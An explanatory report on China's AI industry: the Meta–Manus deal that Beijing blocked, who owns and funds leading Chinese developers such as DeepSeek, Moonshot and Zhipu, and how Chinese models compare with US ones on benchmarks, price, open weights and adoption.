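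In March, Beijing barred Manus's co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China, according to The Next Web's *China orders Meta to unwind its $2 billion acquisition of Manus* (2026). On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and told the parties to withdraw from it. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order is one sentence long, gives no explanation and refers to the Manus "project" without naming a legal entity. The firm interprets the order to mean that a company that moves abroad remains subject to Chinese review if its founders, core technology or research came from China.

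Meta and Manus then unwound the deal, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. In June, WireByte's *Meta Dismantles AI Unit Manus Amid China Regulatory Order* (2026) reported that Meta had cut Manus's staff and systems off from its internal network. So Washington's apparent gain lasted about four months. Beijing's victory may still hurt it later, because ambitious founders now have a reason to start their companies abroad instead of moving there after their first success.

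### The people in the "Who's Who"

Noah Berman's "Who's Who" of Chinese AI came out in February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek's cheap and capable model had surprised American investors. The Wire China introduced it by asking whether there could be "more where DeepSeek came from". It profiles 52 people. WireScreen has since counted that four in five of them have doctorates, two are women and five work at Tsinghua.

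Sixteen of the 52 have worked at Microsoft, most of them at the research laboratory it opened in Beijing in 1998. They include the heads of the start-ups StepFun and 01.AI, the chief technology officer of Alibaba's cloud business, and Lu Qi, the founder of MiraclePlus. An American company thus trained many of China's AI leaders in the ordinary course of business. The documents Ding copied into his Notes app were probably a minor source of expertise by comparison, even if they were as valuable as Google says.

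The group is small enough that some of the same people appear in Chen's court reporting. Kai-Fu Lee, who runs 01.AI, also chairs Sinovation, which turned Ding down. Neil Shen's firm also turned him down. WireScreen added Shen to the list as an investor in four of the five start-ups it studied.

Robin Li of Baidu is on the list, but his company, once called "China's Google", has lost ground. The Wire China's profile of Baidu begins with Li's absence from Xi Jinping's February 2025 meeting with business leaders, whose guests Chen and Cheung identified from video. The profile examines whether Baidu's long investment in AI, especially in driverless taxis, can give it a future. Its taxi service, Apollo Go, already carries passengers in Shenzhen. The missing invitation is weak evidence of political disfavour, since nobody has published the reasons for the guest list, but it does suggest that Beijing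 no longer saw Baidu as an obvious representative of Chinese technology.

### Who pays for the models

The five best-known developers have different sources of money. Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he already owned, so DeepSeek had no outside investors to please in its first years. Alibaba pays for Qwen, its own family of models. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi chatbot, grew on venture capital. Technology companies and public funds backed Zhipu before it listed on the stock market. Baidu, which has been listed for two decades, can draw on its own revenue.

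The figures below for DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu come from WireScreen, which traced Chinese company filings and Zhipu's prospectus in August 2026.

| Developer | Main sources of money | Control | Share held by government bodies | Stock market |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | High-Flyer; from June 2026 reportedly also Tencent, the battery maker CATL and others | Liang Wenfeng holds 81.6% | 0.28% | Private; Shanghai listing reportedly in preparation |
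| Qwen | Alibaba | Alibaba | No separate shareholders | Parent company listed |
| Moonshot | Venture funds, Tencent, Alibaba | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, all through funds and partnerships | Private; Hong Kong listing reportedly in preparation |
| Zhipu | Tencent, Ant, Meituan, venture and public funds, then public investors | Eight shareholders acting together hold 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua | Hong Kong, since 8 January 2026 |
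| Baidu | Its own business and public investors | Robin Li is chairman and chief executive | No comparable figure | Listed |

The percentages for DeepSeek and Moonshot cover only their Chinese operating companies. Many Chinese start-ups also have a foreign holding company, often in the Cayman Islands, in which foreign venture investors hold their shares. Its shareholder register is usually secret, so Yang's 51.8 percent may not be his share of Moonshot as a whole. Alibaba's stake in Moonshot is also uncertain. Press reports have put it anywhere from the mid-teens to 36 percent, and neither company has confirmed a number.

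Alibaba is helping to finance a competitor of its own Qwen models. Tencent, which also develops its own models, has invested in all five start-ups that WireScreen studied: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, StepFun and MiniMax. One explanation is that both companies sell cloud computing, so a start-up they finance may also become a customer.

### Private competitors or instruments of the state?

Ownership mostly supports the view that these are private companies. None of the five start-ups began as a state company. DeepSeek and Moonshot's Chinese company each have a founder who holds a majority stake, and MiniMax's founder controls it through shares with extra votes. The Ding case also fits this view. Ding went to private investors before he found a state-owned one, and a judge who had heard all the evidence thought he wanted the government's money.

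State money is easy to miss, however. None of Moonshot's thirteen direct shareholders is a government body, but WireScreen traced their owners and found eighteen government bodies, from the national pension fund to district offices, that together indirectly hold 18.1 percent of the company. WireScreen sells this kind of tracing and has an interest in showing that it turns up surprises, but its method is clear enough. The pension fund accounts for 7.4 points of the state's share, about two fifths. A pension fund that puts money into an investment fund normally leaves the decisions to the fund's managers, so this part of the state's share looks more like retirement saving than control.

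A national AI fund owns 0.28 percent of DeepSeek and, under the reported terms of the June 2026 financing, is the only outside investor with a vote. The stake is too small to outvote Liang, so it would matter only if it came with special rights or gave officials a better view of what the company is doing.

WireScreen concludes that "private or state-owned?" is the wrong question, and that it is more useful to ask who profits, who votes and through which legal entity. Those questions are better, but they still cover only ownership, and the state has power over any Chinese developer, whoever owns it. Beijing didn't need shares to cancel Manus's sale, stop Manus's founders from travelling or wipe out iFlytek's competition in tutoring. Under regulatory pressure, some developers are already giving up their foreign holding companies, as StepFun did in April 2026.

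There is much less public evidence that the Chinese government directs AI companies' work than that it can forbid their sale. The closest thing to such evidence is the US government's allegations of military ties. It had already accused Zhipu and BAAI, and in June 2026 the Defense Department added Alibaba and Baidu to its list of Chinese military companies. If these companies do build systems for the armed forces, then "private competitor" doesn't fully describe them. But American AI companies also have military customers, and few people call them instruments of the state for that reason.

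The "Who's Who" provides weak evidence against the idea that the Communist Party runs the industry from inside. Seven of the 52 people are Party members and twelve work at institutions on a US restriction list, but only one person is in both groups. Membership is a crude measure of loyalty, and the count of twelve predates the listings of BAAI, Alibaba and Baidu. Still, the overlap would probably be larger if Washington had been blacklisting mainly the Party's own people. On the present evidence, DeepSeek, Moonshot and the others are private companies that compete hard with one another, but the government can overrule their owners whenever it cares enough to.

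## How close Chinese models are to the US frontier

Chen's one story about the quality of Chinese models dates from December 2024, and Rachel Cheung wrote the two main stories that followed. By March 2026, The Wire China's focus had shifted from whether Chinese models could match American ones to who used them and who made money. The best Chinese model of July 2026 was probably a few months behind its American rivals, but Chinese models were much cheaper and, on at least one large marketplace, more popular.

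### From Chen's story to Cheung's scorecard

Chen's story came out in the same week as a new round of US chip restrictions. He found that experts considered China's leading models "on a par with their U.S. rivals", according to The Wire China's newsletter (2024). Chen reported in The Wire China that some even believed Chinese companies could overtake the American leaders. According to Semafor, he credited a large stockpile of chips, talented engineers, brutal competition at home and very cheap energy.

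Of these four advantages, only the stockpile was sure to lose value, because American companies could keep buying better chips. The Wall Street Journal, which Semafor cited alongside Chen's story, expected the gap to widen for that reason.

Six weeks later DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before it answers. Technology stocks lost more than $1 trillion in value, Fortune (2025) reported. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who studies Chinese language models, admitted that "a lot of us, including myself, got this wrong". Chen's sources had been more accurate, although their "on a par" judgement predates R1 and concerns Chinese models in general. The Wire China's coverage after R1 was largely about the people and money behind DeepSeek. It also printed an opinion piece from the think tank RAND calling for smarter export controls in response to DeepSeek's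 success, according to a reader's summary of its back issues.

Cheung's November 2025 story in The Wire China looks at companies that use Chinese models. Brian Chesky, Airbnb's chief executive, preferred Alibaba's Qwen to ChatGPT for the company's customer service chatbot because it was "fast and cheap". The investor Chamath Palihapitiya had moved his company's work to Moonshot's Kimi K2. Other firms may have been using Chinese models without saying so. A new coding tool from the San Francisco start-up Cursor sometimes switched to Chinese characters, so users guessed that it was built on a Chinese model. Cursor did not respond to Cheung's questions.

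The Airbnb example has since weakened. Chesky said the company "relies heavily" on Qwen, according to Chatham House's *Low-cost Chinese AI models forge ahead, even in the US* (2025). But Airbnb later told CNBC that it runs mainly on American models and that its use of Chinese ones is "limited", according to Sinolytics' *China's cheap AI flood*.

Cheung's March 2026 scorecard compared the US and China on power generation, data centres, chips, model capability, popularity with users and industry revenue. The US led in at least four of the six, according to The Wire China's newsletter (2026). China was far ahead in power generation, adding twice Germany's total installed capacity each year. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google together earned more than $86 billion a quarter from cloud computing, while Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei earned less than $8 billion.

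Counting categories gives all six equal weight, but they are not equally important. Spare electricity is of little use to a developer without chips, though it makes older, less efficient chips cheaper to run. In The Wire China's *Scoring the AI Race, a Year after the DeepSeek Shock*, Cheung credited Chinese companies with keeping up with OpenAI and Google, but wrote that the contest was no longer only about building the smartest model. Chen's story in that issue was about Chinese electric cars.

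### Four measures of the gap

People who call Chinese models "close" or "behind" may be talking about scores on fixed tests (benchmarks), the delay since an American model first reached the same level, the price customers pay for work of a given quality, or how much work customers send to the models.

A model can do badly on the first two and well on the others. Cheung reported that the Shanghai start-up MiniMax advertised its M2 model at 8 percent of the price of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Suppose a company has 100 tasks and a choice of two models with that price difference. The American model solves 80 and costs $1 per task. The Chinese model solves 70, a level that American models reached six months earlier, and costs 8 cents per task. The company tries the Chinese model on every task and passes the 30 failures to the American one.

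| Measure | Chinese model | American model |
|---|---|---|
| Score (tasks solved out of 100 if used alone) | 70 | 80 |
| Delay | 6 months | None |
| Price per task | $0.08 | $1.00 |
| Use (tasks received) | 100 | 30 |
| Money earned | $8 | $30 |

The company pays $38 instead of $100 and solves at least as many tasks as it would have with the American model alone. The weaker model handles more than three times as many tasks as the American one, yet the American developer collects almost four fifths of the money. This only works if the company can easily tell when an answer is wrong, because a hidden mistake in a contract could cost far more than the 92 cents saved. A low list price can also be misleading, because developers charge by the amount of text a model processes and some models need much more text to finish the same task.

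Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* reports that businesses similarly use cheaper models for routine coding, summaries and customer service and save the expensive ones for hard problems. Chinese models typically cost users about a fifth as much as foreign ones, according to an estimate Cheung cited from SuperCLUE, a Chinese group that ranks models.

Use of Chinese models has grown quickly on OpenRouter, a US marketplace that gives developers access to hundreds of models. In November 2025 Cheung found four Chinese developers in its top ten. Sinolytics calls the Chinese share of use in that period "a thin sliver." Both can be true if a few American models took most of the traffic. Chinese models overtook American ones on OpenRouter in February 2026 and later reached more than four times their volume. By July they held the top five places.

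But OpenRouter doesn't count customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, which makes American models look less popular than they are. It also leaves out companies that run a downloaded model on their own machines, so it understates the use of open-weight models. OpenRouter makes it easy to compare prices and switch models, so its users may care more about cost than the average business does.

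### Why developers release their weights

ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* found that nearly every notable Chinese model of 2025 was open. Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun all began with closed models and switched to open ones after R1, according to Interconnects' *Ranking the Chinese Open Model Builders*.

One reason developers publish their models' weights is to reach more users than their own computing capacity allows. Moonshot ran out of capacity and had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it launched its Kimi K3 model in July 2026. When a developer publishes a model's weights, cloud companies elsewhere can run the model on their own chips. "You basically unlock all that extra compute capacity that other people have invested in," Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American for its article *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*.

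Open weights also help with trust, because a customer that runs the model on its own servers doesn't need to send data to a Chinese company. In a July 2025 survey that Cheung cited, up to 82 percent of users were open to Chinese models if the computers running them were outside China. Some doubts remain, because the training data usually stays private and researchers have found political bias and censorship in some Chinese models.

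Outsiders may also improve an open model or build products that make it more popular. Univa, a South Korean company that processes documents for government departments, told customers in September 2025 that Qwen had helped it cut costs by 30 percent. Alibaba counts more than 170,000 models built on Qwen. Stanford HAI adds that publishing models earns researchers credibility abroad, and that government support has played a substantial role.

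Chinese developers lose much less by letting others host their models than they would if they could charge OpenAI's prices at home. Rui Ma, who runs the research firm Tech Buzz China, told Cheung that Chinese companies still mainly serve Chinese customers and that "no one's going to pay OpenAI prices".

When a developer releases a model for download, other companies can sell access to it, perhaps at a lower price, and competitors can study it and build on it. The developer cannot take back copies that people have already downloaded. It can still sell subscriptions and access through its own servers, but Cheung said on The Wire China's podcast in May 2026 that investors increasingly wondered how MiniMax and Zhipu would make money.

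Baidu resisted open models for longer than most Chinese AI companies. Its chief executive, Robin Li, was one of China's strongest advocates of closed models until June 2025, when the company released its Ernie 4.5 models openly. Stanford HAI attributes such changes partly to pressure from the success of permissively licensed rivals. Baidu's best model still appeared to be closed in December 2025, when one of its models shared first place on the leaderboard Chatbot Arena but none ranked among the 25 best open-weight models there.

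Other companies limit their releases in less obvious ways. MiniMax published its text models in 2025 but kept its image and video models closed, and Tencent attached strict licences to its language models. OraCore's *China’s Open-Source AI Play Is Pressuring U.S. Labs* points out that a developer can also publish a smaller version and keep the main model private. Through 2025, the general trend was toward greater openness. Alibaba limited some of its 2024 models to research but released its 2025 Qwen3 models under a licence that allows almost any use. DeepSeek and Zhipu continued to release flagship models openly in 2026.

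### Test results and the models of 2026

On Chatbot Arena, people compare two anonymous answers to the same question and choose the better one. On 4 December 2025, models from Google DeepMind, xAI and OpenAI scored slightly higher than the best from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Baidu. The differences were so small that the leaderboard ranked them all joint first.

Chinese models clearly led among open-weight models. Twenty-two Chinese releases ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the best open model from an American company. Zhipu's GLM-4.6 scored 1,442 points, compared with 1,368 for gpt-oss-120b. On the site's rating scale, which comes from chess, a 74-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-rated model in about 60 percent of direct comparisons.

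The order changes on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines ten evaluations. There, gpt-oss-120b scored 59 and GLM-4.6 scored 56. Only three of the 22 Chinese releases beat the American model, led by Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with 66. Voters may reward pleasant answers as well as correct ones, so the index is probably the better guide to difficult work.

Developers' own scores need more caution. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main body for testing AI, found in 2025 that many leading models performed differently in independent tests than their developers had reported. According to CAISI's data on use, by February 2025 people had uploaded more models derived from Chinese base models than from American ones to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

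DeepSeek released V4 with open weights on 24 April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3 percent, for each piece of text it processes. It needs 27 percent as much computation and 10 percent as much working memory as DeepSeek's previous model, V3.2, according to Digital Applied. CnTechPost reported that Zhipu promoted its open GLM-5.1 as able to work continuously for eight hours, though a model can work that long and still get the wrong result.

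How close Alibaba's Qwen 3.7 Max appears to the US frontier depends on the comparison. In May 2026, Digital Applied reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on three tests of coding and tool use. Opus 4.6 was no longer the newest American model by then, so beating it did not put Alibaba at the frontier. BestHub ranked a preview version of Qwen 3.7 Max first among Chinese models that month, but only 13th in the world.

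Moonshot came closer with Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that it unveiled on 17 July 2026 and promised to release openly within ten days. In the company's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but lost to Claude Fable 5 and, on some tests, to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did especially well at searching the web and handling business tasks. If these results are right, Anthropic reached K3's level somewhere between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which would put K3 a few months behind.

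The gap was smaller than many people had expected. Fortune (2026) reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had thought a Chinese model this close to the best American ones was at least six months away. In May, he had said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. K3's published results don't refute that estimate, because they mostly cover other skills.

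The Trump administration soon accused Moonshot of using "covert" methods to build K3 using Fable, though it did not necessarily consider them illegal, Fortune (2026) reported. If the accusation is true, K3 is still as capable as its scores suggest, but Moonshot depended on an American frontier model to build it. Copying a leader's work is a good way to catch up, but it is much less likely to put a company ahead. Anthropic and OpenAI have also released stronger models since July, so K3's launch scores probably make the gap look smaller than it is in December.

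### Whether the gap is closing

Chinese models shared first place on Chatbot Arena in 2025, and K3 arrived months earlier than expected, which suggests that the gap is small and closing. However, Chen's sources already saw parity in December 2024, and K3 was still behind Fable 5 nineteen months later. The gap seems to shrink with each major Chinese release and grow again with the next American one. Even if Chinese models stay six months behind, the difference in ability could be growing, because models improve more in six months when progress is fast.

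Other observers think the gap will last because China lacks computing power. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* calls computing power arguably AI's most fundamental ingredient, since developers need it to test new methods. In January 2026, people from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). The warning is more credible because Zhipu had gone public that same week and had reason to sound confident. Alibaba's Lin said American companies put huge computing resources into research on the next generation of models while "we are relatively stretched thin", Egypt Independent reported.

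American companies also plan to spend much more than Alibaba. Cheung said in May that five American companies had committed $600 billion to capital spending this year, while Alibaba planned 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) over three years. That averages roughly $120 billion per American company this year and $18 billion a year for Alibaba.

DeepSeek reportedly bought 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the US tightened its controls, according to ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*. This fits Chen's point about stockpiles and means that DeepSeek's success doesn't settle the matter. But the forecast that the gap would widen is now two years old, and K3's scores in July 2026 gave little sign of it. So far, Moonshot's closed subscription page is clearer evidence of the shortage than its test results are.

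A third view is that the gap matters less than adoption. Chan argues that Chinese developers focus on efficiency, adoption and physical uses of AI while Americans obsess over artificial general intelligence, according to Brookings (2026). MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes a strategy of winning market share by spreading cheap models widely. The OpenRouter figures support this view, but the revenue figures in Cheung's scorecard count against it. The view is more convincing for customer service than for cyberattacks or military research, where a few months' lead on the hardest tasks could matter a great deal.

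Adoption of Chinese models depends on low prices, which may not last. Zhipu raised its prices when it released GLM-5.1, and at the end of May The Wire China reported that other Chinese AI services were being forced to do the same. If a chip shortage keeps pushing prices up, Chinese models will spread more slowly, even among customers who don't need the best model.
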